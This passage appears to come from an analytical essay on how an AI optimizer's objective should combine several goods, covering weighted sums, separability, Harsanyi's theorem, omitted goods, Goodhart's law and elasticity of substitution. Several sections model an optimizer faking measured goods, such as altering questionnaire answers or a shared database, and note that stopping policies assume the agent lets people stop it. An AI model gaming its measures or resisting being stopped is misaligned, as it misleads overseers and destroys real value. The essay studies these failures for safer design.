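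Hurka doubts that such cases rule out adding. Suppose someone reads a poem without enjoying it while enjoying a piece of chocolate. Pleasure and poetry are both present, but together they seem to lack the extra value they would have if the person enjoyed the poem. He argues that this extra value depends on the pleasure fitting its object. Once that fit counts as part of what is valuable, the whole may be worth just the sum of its parts. A designer who agrees can keep the weighted sum but must list pleasure taken in poetry as a good. An objective that scores pleasure and poetry separately would rate the chocolate eater as highly as someone who enjoyed the poem equally, whether it adds the two scores or multiplies them.

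A defender of organic unities can answer with a future Yudkowsky imagines, in which people delight in discoveries they have not made. Their delight would be a fitting response to a real discovery, so a sum that includes the value of fitting attitudes would count it in full and leave out only the value of the missing knowledge. Anyone who thinks this delight is nearly worthless needs a rule that makes its value depend on whether the discovery is real.

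### Separability

The main argument for adding values together is separability. Applied to places and times, this means that the worth of something new here does not depend on unrelated things far away or long ago. Suppose the value of music were the square root of the number of concerts ever held. The first concert would add 1, but a concert after 100 others would add only 0.05. If archaeologists then discovered that a vanished civilization had held thousands of concerts that have no effect on anyone alive, tonight's concert would be worth less than everyone had thought, although nothing about the music or the audience had changed.

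Separability between goods is a different condition. It means that comparisons among amounts of some goods do not depend on the fixed amounts of the others. When there are more than two goods and the amounts vary continuously, this is enough for a complete ranking to be additive, according to the summary in *notes on separability* (2023). With only two goods, say happiness x and knowledge y, the ranking must pass a stricter test known as double cancellation:

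If (x₁, y₁) is better than (x₂, y₂), and (x₂, y₃) is better than (x₃, y₁), then (x₁, y₃) is better than (x₃, y₂).

To see why, suppose every amount has its own score, and add the two comparisons together. The scores of x₂ and y₁ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third comparison. A designer could ask people to make these comparisons and check whether their answers fit the pattern. But separability between goods doesn't justify fixed weights, because a ranking can pass this test without being linear. A sum of square roots passes, and so does a product of positive amounts, because the product ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the amounts' logarithms.

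If value is separable between places, it is linear in one sense, since two identical and unconnected planets are worth twice as much as one. How extreme the best outcome is depends on the smallest unit whose value is unaffected by its surroundings. If that unit is a moment of experience, the optimizer may mass-produce the best moment, as with Bostrom's hedonium. If it is a whole life or a whole community, the optimizer will copy the best one, with whatever mixture of goods it contains. The optimizer will produce a world of pure beauty only if a unit is small enough to contain beauty and nothing else.

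The natural objection to separability concerns repetition. Separability implies that a second planet, identical to the first, adds as much value as the first did. People who value novelty for its own sake may well think it adds less. An objective that reflects their view has to take account of what exists elsewhere, even if it treats other things, such as relief from pain, as equally valuable every time.

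Limits on how much a good can count also have odd results within a single life. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer, 2017) starts from the claim that a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain cannot rise above some level of well-being, however much knowledge or friendship it contains. Someone who believes in several goods could account for this by setting a threshold of pain past which the other goods can add only a limited amount. But then two lives could differ by only a tiny amount of pain and fall on either side of the threshold. If both gain ever more knowledge, in equal amounts, the well-being of the life with less pain grows without limit, while the other's stays below a ceiling.

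The alternative is to cap how much the other goods can contribute to any life. In Pummer's example, the cap is 1,000. Increasing those goods from 5 units to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999, while increasing them from 500 units to 20 million adds less than 0.01. He finds it implausible that the larger increase should hardly matter when the smaller one matters so much. He counts both problems in favor of hedonism, which avoids them only by going back to a single good. A pluralist can reply that diminishing returns are supposed to make later increases matter less, or can reject Pummer's starting claim about painful lives.

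### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that can look like a proof that weighted sums are correct. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, meaning options that give each possible outcome some probability. The theorem has three conditions:

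- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which are rules of consistency for choices under risk.
- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

When all three hold, the overall ranking matches the expected sum of everyone's utilities, provided that each person's utility is on a suitable scale.

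These utilities come from comparing gambles. Suppose that someone considers 25 hours of leisure for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100 hours. Then 25 hours has a utility halfway between the other two, as it would if utility were the square root of the hours. If two such people share 100 hours, giving one of them everything produces a total utility of 10, and an even split produces 14.1. A balanced split can therefore maximize a sum of utilities, because the theorem doesn't restrict how utility grows with the amount of a good.

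A designer might apply the theorem to goods by replacing the people with happiness and knowledge. The result would again be a sum of utilities, one for each good, and each could have diminishing returns. But the condition about agreement is harder to accept for goods. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of a world with both goods or a world with neither, and another gives an even chance of happiness alone or knowledge alone. Each good has the same chance in both lotteries, so the condition makes the lotteries equally good. Anyone who thinks happiness and knowledge are worth more together will prefer the first lottery. Applying the theorem to goods therefore assumes that there are no organic unities. The original condition has a similar weakness, since people who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject it, as Greaves notes.

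The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi never showed that these utilities measure well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. If utility were the square root of well-being, adding utilities would give extra weight to people who are badly off, which utilitarianism does not do. Greaves replies that before decision theory the term "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to make it exact. Fleurbaey and Mongin, in *The utilitarian relevance of the aggregation theorem*, start instead from a utilitarian sum that ranks outcomes without risk. They prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum.

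Neither defense makes value linear in hours of leisure or units of knowledge. But if the utilities already reflect diminishing returns, taking another square root of each utility before adding would count those returns twice and violate Harsanyi's conditions.

### Linear and bounded views of a large future

*No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, in MacAskill's 2025 series *Better Futures*) compares linear and bounded values at the scale on which a very capable optimizer might work. It also measures value by gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two.

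On a linear view, a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system would score almost nothing. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. A future that used every galaxy could still fall far short, because linear views are separable at large scales. Some arrangement must therefore yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Forethought suggests that this might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. It expects nearly all other arrangements to be far less valuable.

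On such a view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is also far better than a guarantee of the happy solar system. A person can hold the view and still think it wrong to take that gamble. Even so, this ranking is a strong reason to prefer a bounded view, on which value cannot exceed some ceiling. Defenders of linearity can reply that people's intuitions are often insensitive to scale, and that nobody can picture the difference between one flourishing solar system and billions of galaxies.

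Bounded views have problems too. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is as large as leading theories imply, there is probably a great deal of value elsewhere. Anything humanity adds is then a small change, and a curve is almost straight over a small change. Suppose a good's value is x/(x + 1,000), where x is the number of units, and a million units already exist elsewhere. Ten more units then add ten times as much value as one more, to within 0.001%. An optimizer that applied such a rule to each good would face nearly fixed weights, so with constant costs it would again put all its resources into one good.

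If the ceiling instead applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the view can rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. The view also has to combine goods with bads, and Forethought finds problems with both ways of doing so. If goods and bads have separate curves of the same shape, and one happy solar system provides half the maximum value, then one miserable solar system takes away the same amount. A civilization spanning 10²² stars would then fall short of a "mostly great" future because of misery around one of them. If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough good ones to offset them scores zero, and adding one happy solar system makes it mostly great.

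The essay concludes that on most plausible views, a near-best future is a narrow target. People drawn to a bounded view may still find these results easier to accept than giving up a happy solar system for one chance in 100,000. They can also deny that every two futures can be compared, a position the essay sets aside but doesn't call unreasonable.

Making the value of each good depend on the others does not widen the range of outcomes that count as good. The essay also models the value of the future as the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one score is close to zero.

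A designer who doesn't know whether value is linear can still compare the two possible mistakes. One is to split the budget evenly when value is linear. With four goods and constant costs, the most efficient good still gets a quarter of the budget, so the split achieves at least a quarter of the best possible score. In the earlier example, it achieved 107.5 out of 200. The other mistake is to spend the whole budget on one good, such as beauty, when the goods are worth something only together. The result is then worth nothing. Balance seems the better choice, because it risks losing at most three-quarters of the possible value rather than all of it.

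That reasoning assumes that a full score on one view matters as much as a full score on the other. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. In the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who treated the best feasible future as equally important on every view would have had to cut the unbounded linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, merely because the universe turned out to be bigger. The essay argues that, if anything, more is at stake between extinction and the best future on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. In that case, losing three-quarters of what the linear view values could be worse than losing everything at stake on a bounded view.

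## Checking the weights, the list and the measures for errors

In most of the examples so far, the designer chose the right weights, listed every good and measured each one accurately. A designer can get any of these wrong. These errors differ in how much harm they do, and a different aggregation rule helps with only some of them.

### How much a wrong weight can cost

Take the earlier case of two goods, a and b, in which people's values are 2a + b and the agent's objective is a + 2b. The agent measures both goods perfectly. How much people lose depends on the frontier:

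| Frontier | Best outcome for people | Where the agent goes | Value to people | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle, up to 100 of either good | 89 of a, 45 of b (worth 224) | 45 of a, 89 of b | 179 | 80% |
| Straight, from 100 of a to 100 of b | 100 of a (worth 200) | 100 of b | 100 | 50% |
| Straight, from 100 of a to 51 of b | 100 of a (worth 200) | 51 of b | 51 | 26% |

The last row is close to the worst this error can do. Dividing the agent's weight for each good by the weight people give it yields 0.5 for a and 2 for b, so the agent's score for any outcome is between 0.5 and 2 times its value to people. The agent's choice scores at least as high as the outcome people would like best, so its value to people is at least 0.5/2, or a quarter, of the best outcome's value.

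The same reasoning works for any number of goods and any feasible set, as long as people's values are a weighted sum and no amount of a good is negative. If every weight is within 10% of the correct one, people keep at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best possible value. A small error can still replace a world of beauty with a world of play, but the second world is nearly as good if value is linear.

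This reassurance doesn't hold if the goods are valuable only together. When each unit of a good always takes the same amount of resources to produce, maximizing a weighted sum almost always produces a world with only one good. Correcting the weights cannot help, so the designer has to change the rule for combining the goods.

Cross and colleagues study a more general case, in which people's value and the agent's score can each be any continuous function that increases with every good. As with the restaurant, at least one such score leads a powerful enough agent to the point on the frontier that people like least. Wrong trade-offs alone therefore can't leave people worse off than they would be at that point.

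The proof builds such a score for a chosen point on the frontier. Any feasible outcome with more of one good than this point has less of another, so one can draw a downward-sloping curve that passes through the point and otherwise stays outside the feasible set. If the agent gives every outcome on the curve the same score, and higher scores to outcomes beyond it, the chosen point becomes the best the agent can reach.

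This result gives no reason to think that a more complicated rule is safer than a weighted sum. On the inward-curving frontier described earlier, a weighted sum always chooses an end, which people with values 2a + b would rate at 200 or 100. Multiplying the two amounts leads the agent to 25 of each, which those people would rate at only 75. A rule that rewards balance helps if people value balance and does harm if they don't. (Where it does match their values, diminishing returns can also soften errors in the weights.)

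The theorem also suggests checking how bad the worst point on the frontier would be. In the four-good example, if the designer's own values are linear with the stated weights, the worst point is a world with only friendship, which is still worth 50 out of a possible 200. If the designer finds any of the four one-good worlds intolerable, the exact weights matter much more.

To estimate how likely training is to produce a harmful score, Cross and colleagues would need to know how probable each scoring function is. Trained models seem to favor simple functions, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency alone doesn't determine those probabilities. An agent that reaches the frontier can end in the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus in which the two goods trade off between opposite tips. Compared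 with either tip, every other feasible state has more of one good and less of the other.

In an earlier geometric account, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treated an agent's possible patterns of behavior as a flat-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Training moves the agent in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a side, and then along that side. The true reward rises at first if its direction is less than a right angle from the proxy's, but it can fall once the agent turns. If the angle passes a threshold, the best policy for the proxy jumps to a different corner.

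Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small simulated environments, and in 19.3% of them the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder. They prevented every such fall by stopping the optimization early, using a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. But stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

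### Goods missing from the list

Leaving a good out of the sum gives it a weight of zero, and the limit on losses from wrong weights then gives no protection. In the recommendation system that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore include only revenue and engagement quality in the agent's score, not content diversity or well-being. Suppose that the squares of the amounts of these four goods still cannot add up to more than 100, and that no amount can fall below zero.

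Before optimization, the system shows content in chronological order, which is good for diversity and well-being. If the four amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the agent moves resources steadily to the two goods it scores, the world changes as follows:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
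| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent improves the world, because revenue and engagement quality were too low. Partway through, it reaches the best feasible world, but its score gives it no reason to stop. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

Both omitted goods end at their minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts. If well-being were above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by reducing well-being slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it would not yet have reached an optimum. The same argument applies to any continuous score that rises whenever a listed good rises, including a sum of square roots as well as a weighted sum.

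A designer therefore cannot protect well-being by combining revenue and engagement quality differently. Even using the lower of the two as the score would not help. That score does not rise every time one of them does, but the agent could use resources taken from well-being to raise both. Hard caps fall outside the theorem, because an agent that has reached every cap has no further use for the resources.

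The theorem assumes that reducing an omitted good always frees something the agent can use. Doing so often frees attention or money, but not when the same activity produces both the omitted good and a listed one. If an objective lists knowledge and omits friendship, an agent that funds study groups still produces friendship as a by-product, and removing it would save nothing. Friendship is protected only until the agent finds a cheaper way to produce knowledge alone.

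When an omitted good reaches its minimum in the recommendation example, the total falls from a possible 20 to 14.1. If the agent's score included three of the four goods, the total would end at 17.3. These losses are modest because the total counts a complete absence of well-being as only zero points. People who think a platform without any well-being is worthless would judge the same outcomes as much worse.

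In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness to identify when the loss has no limit. Here it roughly means that, for any level of value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or is worth less than that level. The condition ignores the minimum amounts of the goods. The researchers prove that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete list will push true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough.

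Diminishing returns and rising costs both tend to make this condition hold, because each further unit of the listed goods becomes less worthwhile while the omitted goods keep falling. So the circumstances that make a mixture of goods best also make it dangerous to leave one out. With linear values and constant costs, an omission often doesn't matter. In the four-good example, a designer could forget happiness, knowledge and friendship without changing the outcome, because the optimizer would produce only beauty anyway.

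### Neth's objections and two kinds of balance

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition. One is that it is too weak to guarantee that optimizing the proxy makes things worse. The theorem predicts a large loss only if an omitted good can fall far enough, and in many cases it can't.

His example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, which cannot be negative. True value is x + y, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best feasible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty, since 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2^0 is 1. The world's value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each, although the compactness condition holds in both cases.

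Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the value of the world is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This formula ranks all outcomes as x + y does, and an agent that scores only happiness still ends up at the same corner. But every state is now worth at least 0, however little happiness or beauty it contains, so the compactness condition fails. Whether an omission is harmful should not depend on a change in the scale of value that leaves every comparison the same.

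He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted good is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the agent cannot reach the best world, because every omitted good ends up at its minimum by the first theorem. If Actual Balance holds, the agent will eventually make the world worse than it was at the start. A designer can check both conditions without measuring value precisely. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance requires knowing only which states are better or worse than the present.

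Both conditions are easier to apply than compactness. A designer can ask whether people would trade the present world for any world with no beauty. In Neth's example, the answer is no if the world starts with 3 of each good, and yes if it starts with 2.

Actual Balance can also miss a harmful omission. In the recommendation example, the starting world is worth 16. A world with no well-being could be worth up to 17.3 if the other three goods were in balance, and so could a world with no diversity. The condition therefore fails for each omitted good separately. But the agent removes both, which leaves a world worth only 14.1. A designer should therefore also consider omitted goods in combination.

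### Changing the list as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the agent hold every omitted good constant, if it can. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided that the score values the listed goods correctly. The second is for people to change the list as the agent works. This is not enough by itself, because an agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone can react, in which case the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

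Combining the two remedies works much better. At each stage, people list the good that adds the most value per unit of resources and the good that adds the least, and the agent holds the rest constant. In the recommendation example, they might first list revenue and diversity, which stand at 1 and 7. The agent evens them out at 5 each, raising the total from 16 to 18. People then list engagement quality and well-being, which the agent also evens out at 5 each, raising the total to 20. The agent reaches the best feasible world, although its score never includes more than two goods at a time.

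Neth points out that people must be able to measure every good, and how much each one matters at every stage. If they could do that, they would hardly need an incomplete list. He suggests a less demanding policy of stopping optimization when things start getting worse overall. People then need to know only the direction of change, although even that can be hard to judge if harm appears late or has a cause other than the optimization. The policy also assumes that the agent will let people stop it.

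These remedies all limit or redirect the agent, and none depends on a special formula for combining the listed goods. Adding the missing good to the list is more direct, but the designer then needs a way to measure it.

### Faked goods compete with real ones

To include gaming in the weighted sum, treat each measured amount as a real part x plus a faked part f:

V = w₁(x₁ + f₁) + w₂(x₂ + f₂) + ... + wₙ(xₙ + fₙ)

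A real unit and a fake unit of the same good add equally to the score, but they may take different amounts of resources to produce. The optimizer now has two ways to raise each measure, so it compares twice as many options. If the resources needed per unit are constant, it puts everything into the option with the highest weight per unit of resources, whether real or fake.

In the four-good example, real beauty has the highest ratio, 2. A fake takes over the whole budget if it yields more than that:

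| Good | Weight | Cost of a real unit | A fake takes the whole budget if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Friendship | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Beauty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose happiness scores come from a questionnaire, and the optimizer can fake a unit of happiness by altering the answers, using one unit of resources. With 100 units of resources, it fakes 100 units of happiness, for a score of 400, and produces nothing of value. The measure with the greatest weight needs the most protection, because each fake unit of it adds the most to the score. A designer might have missed this because the optimizer was ignoring happiness before the exploit existed, so the questionnaire seemed not to matter.

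A rule that rewards balance changes both how much damage occurs and when it occurs. If the score is the product of the four measured amounts, the optimizer spends a quarter of its budget on each measure. When fake happiness has a cost of 1, the optimizer fakes happiness but still produces real knowledge, friendship and beauty, worth 87.5 by the original weights. This is far better than nothing, unless the other goods are worthless without happiness.

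But the product can also lead the optimizer to fake goods that it would not fake under a weighted sum. If faking happiness takes 3 units of resources, its ratio under the weighted sum is only 1.33, so the optimizer still produces real beauty. Under the product, the optimizer has to raise the happiness measure too, and it fakes happiness because producing real happiness takes 5 units. To prevent this under the product, the designer must make faking each good take more resources than producing it.

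### Why a longer list gives more chances to cheat

Suppose each measure has a 10% chance of containing an exploit cheap enough to beat every honest use of the budget, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n measures contains such an exploit is 1 − 0.9^n:

| Number of measures | Chance of at least one cheap exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

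Under a weighted sum with constant costs, one such exploit is enough to divert the whole budget. To keep the overall risk at 10% with 20 measures, the designer would have to reduce each measure's risk to about 0.5%. Adding goods to avoid omissions therefore also creates more opportunities for gaming, especially since the goods left off a first list are often the hardest to measure.

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and flaws in real measures are unlikely to be independent. If all 20 measures came from the same kind of questionnaire, they might share the same flaw, and the chance that at least one could be exploited could be as low as 10%. But an optimizer that found that flaw could use it to fake all 20 goods, and a rule that rewards balance would not preserve any of them.

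Testing can reveal some exploits, but it may miss the ones that matter. In another of their models, Cross and colleagues consider a test that compares the agent's scores with people's values on a random sample of states. They show that however strict the test is, some score can agree with people's values almost everywhere, yet have a very narrow spike that makes it highest at the worst possible state. They say such a score is not particularly natural, so the proof doesn't mean that training would produce one.

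Optimization makes rare errors more important because it searches for high scores. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and an agent estimates their value with a typical error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a typical error of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but there is about a 90% chance that the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five. With more actions to choose from, the agent is more likely to find one whose value it greatly overestimates.

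The economist Charles Goodhart observed a related problem in 1975: statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. Choosing the highest score can favor options that scored well through lucky errors, or it can lead to unusual conditions in which the measure no longer works. An intervention can break the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Another agent with its own goals can also exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant add that similar problems arise when several measures are used.

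Some imperfect measures remain useful under heavy optimization. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a case in which the measure and the good are positively correlated and follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. If the correlation is 0.8, a state five standard deviations above average on the measure is expected to be four above average on the good. The good falls short of the measure, but choosing the highest score is still the best policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimization does not always reduce true performance, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

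Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance where further optimization will begin to do harm, so they need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Garrabrant's case shows that, for some measures, further optimization never begins to do harm. But a designer would need strong evidence that a measure was of this kind, and data from ordinary conditions may provide little information about the extreme states a powerful optimizer can reach.

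### When several measures make faking harder

The 88% figure is for 20 measures of 20 different goods. Several measures of the same good can have the opposite effect. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone.

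If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade more than an hour of study. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of study earns an average of 2 points, while an hour of cheating or copying earns 1.5. With these numbers, studying raises the grade most whenever the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of it, because studying improves both scores at once, even though each score is easier to fake than to earn.

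This works only if faking is not too easy. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can then match the scores from an hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, which leaves 0.2 hours to raise the scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case, no grading rule under which higher scores never lower the grade can make the student study. They also prove that if any rule of this type can produce the effort the teacher wants, some weighted sum can too.

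That second result has limits, so there may still be reason to look for a better aggregation rule. The teacher must know how much each activity raises each score to choose the right weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan also count a rule as successful if the mixture of activities the teacher wants only ties with other mixtures for the best grade, which gives the student no reason to choose it over them. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports later work on a model with many agents, in which nonlinear rules can achieve more than linear ones.

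The designer of the four-good objective could use the same method to protect happiness. Suppose three separate instruments measure happiness, each with a third of its weight, and the optimizer can fake a unit on any one of them with one unit of budget. A real unit of happiness raises all three readings. Faking now adds only 1.33 to the score per unit of budget, less than the 2 from real beauty, so the optimizer no longer fakes happiness. The designer would have to protect every other vulnerable good similarly, because the optimizer could exploit any one that was still easy to fake.

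Several checks can catch even more fakes if any one of them can reject the work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives a limit on gaming for an AI agent whose work must pass several independent checks. The limit shrinks multiplicatively with each added check, so three checks that each miss 10% of fakes would together miss only 0.1%. A weighted sum of the same three results would be less strict, because a high enough score on one check could make up for a failure on another.

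Both methods depend on the measures failing separately. Three instruments that send their results to the same database offer little protection if the optimizer can alter the database. Measures that seem independent in ordinary use may still share such a weakness, and a powerful optimizer has a strong incentive to find it. A designer therefore needs to check whether a single action could fake several measures at once, as well as how closely their results agree.

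## Giving each good diminishing returns

Under the weighted sum, the whole budget went to beauty because each unit cost the same and the two-hundredth added as much to the score as the first. With diminishing returns, spending the same amount on some other good eventually adds more. How soon that happens depends on how fast the returns diminish, and with some curves that look safe, nearly the whole budget still goes to one cheap good.

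### The constant-elasticity family

Economists use a family of aggregation rules that runs from the weighted sum at one end to fixed proportions at the other. A single number, the elasticity of substitution σ, picks out each member:

V = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + ... + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is infinite, r is 1 and the formula is the weighted sum. If σ is 2, r is one half and the formula adds up square roots. As σ approaches 1, r approaches 0, and the rule approaches ranking outcomes by the weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts, provided the weights add up to one (a designer can always rescale them so that they do). As σ approaches 0, only the smallest amount counts, so the optimizer buys the goods in fixed proportions, which in this version of the formula means equal amounts of each.

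If producing a unit of beauty takes 1% fewer resources relative to producing a unit of knowledge, the optimizer raises its ratio of beauty to knowledge by about σ percent, where σ is the elasticity.

The rule for spending follows from the usual condition that the next unit of budget must add the same value wherever it goes. Under this formula, one more unit of budget spent on good i adds value in proportion to (wᵢ/cᵢ) × xᵢ^(−1/σ), where cᵢ is the cost of a unit. Setting this equal for all goods makes each amount proportional to (wᵢ/cᵢ)^σ. Multiplying by the cost gives the spending:

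good i's share of the budget is proportional to wᵢ^σ × cᵢ^(1−σ)

Wang (2022), in *Constant Elasticity of Substitution(CES) Demand System and Price Aggregator*, derives the same amounts for a consumer facing market prices. The power 1/r around the whole sum makes no difference to the shares. As Edmond, in *Aside on quantity and price indices with CES utility*, sets up the problem, the score can be any increasing function of the formula. (Anyone copying from that note should know that its printed demand functions swap the two goods' weights.)

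The table shows the percentage shares of the budget for the four-good example, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and costs of 5, 3, 4 and 0.5. The last column shows beauty's share if its cost falls to a thousandth of what it was.

| σ | Happiness | Knowledge | Friendship | Beauty | Beauty when 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (weighted sum) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (square roots) | 35 | 33 | 11 | 22 | 99.6 |
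| 1.5 | 38 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 20 |
| 1 (logarithms) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 27 | 26 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 40 | 24 | 32 | 4 | under 0.01 |

The square-root shares match those of a weighted sum whose costs rise with the square of the quantity. With those rising costs, spending s on a good buys √(s/c) units, each worth w, for a total of w√(s/c). With square-root scoring, the same spending buys s/c units, which also score w√(s/c). A designer can therefore build this balance into the objective even when unit costs are constant.

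With logarithms, how the optimizer divides its budget doesn't depend on the goods' costs. The next unit of a good adds w/x and costs c, so one more unit of budget adds w/(cx), which is the weight divided by the amount already spent on that good. The optimizer makes this ratio equal across goods, so it spends in proportion to the weights, and the designer can read the weights as shares of the budget.

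### When one good becomes a thousand times cheaper

Every rule in the table except the weighted sum produces a reasonable mixture at the original costs. Their results diverge when beauty's cost falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, as it might if the optimizer found a way to mass-produce beauty.

With square roots, the optimizer spends 99.6% of its budget on beauty when beauty becomes a thousand times cheaper. Happiness falls from 7 units to 0.03, knowledge from 11 to 0.05, and friendship from 2.7 to 0.01, while beauty rises from 43 units to about 199,000. The optimizer already spends half its budget on beauty when beauty is 3.6 times cheaper, and 90% when it is about 32 times cheaper.

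Under logarithms, beauty's share stays at 10%. That share now yields 20,000 units of beauty instead of 20, but the optimizer still produces 8 units of happiness, 10 of knowledge and 5 of friendship. The economics teaching site EconPort notes that, similarly, a consumer with this kind of objective doesn't change their demand for one good when the price of another changes.

At σ = 0.5, beauty's share falls from about 6% to 0.2%. Beauty is now so easy to supply that the optimizer moves most of beauty's former share to the other goods, each of which rises by about 7%. The amount of beauty still increases, from 13 units to 433.

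When a good's cost falls by a factor of k, the ratio of spending on it to spending on any other good is multiplied by k^(σ−1). For a thousandfold fall, that multiplier is 1,000 at σ = 2, about 32 at σ = 1.5, 2 at σ = 1.1 and 1 under logarithms (σ = 1). If σ is above 1, a large enough fall in cost gives that good nearly all the spending. A designer can therefore choose between these rules by deciding whether a good's share of the world's resources should rise, stay the same or fall if it became a thousand times cheaper.

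So checking that the value function is concave isn't enough. The square root is concave, and it also meets the Inada conditions, a stricter set of requirements that economists often impose on such curves. Under these conditions, more of a good always adds value, but each further unit adds less than the last. The value of the next unit falls toward zero as the amount grows and rises without limit as the amount approaches zero. The last condition guarantees that every good gets some amount, but that amount can be tiny, such as 0.03 units of happiness.

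The same calculation applies when a good can be faked. Suppose real beauty still costs 0.5, but the optimizer can fake a unit on the beauty measure for 0.0005. The measure adds real and fake units together, so they are perfect substitutes whatever σ is, and under every rule in the family the optimizer makes only fakes and no real beauty. It wastes 10% of the budget on them under logarithms, 99.6% under square roots, and only 0.2% at σ = 0.5. A low elasticity therefore protects only the other goods, as the product of the four measures did in the earlier example of faked happiness.

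Logarithms still let a large enough gain in one good make up for a severe loss in another. In the four-good example, friendship has twice the weight of beauty, so a plan that destroys 99% of friendship scores as well as before if it multiplies beauty by 10,000. If each good separately takes a constant amount of resources per unit, the optimizer has no reason to make that trade, because it can have the extra beauty and keep the friendship. But if the easiest way of making beauty also ruins friendships, the optimizer may well make the trade.

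Logarithms also leave the optimizer using all its resources. With weights that add up to one, doubling the budget raises the score by 0.69, whether the budget starts at 100 or 100 billion. At σ = 0.5, each good's contribution takes the form −w/x, which rises toward zero without reaching it, so more of each good still raises the score. The optimizer therefore still has a reason to use anything the designer left off the list as raw material. Only a ceiling that it can reach would give it a reason to stop.

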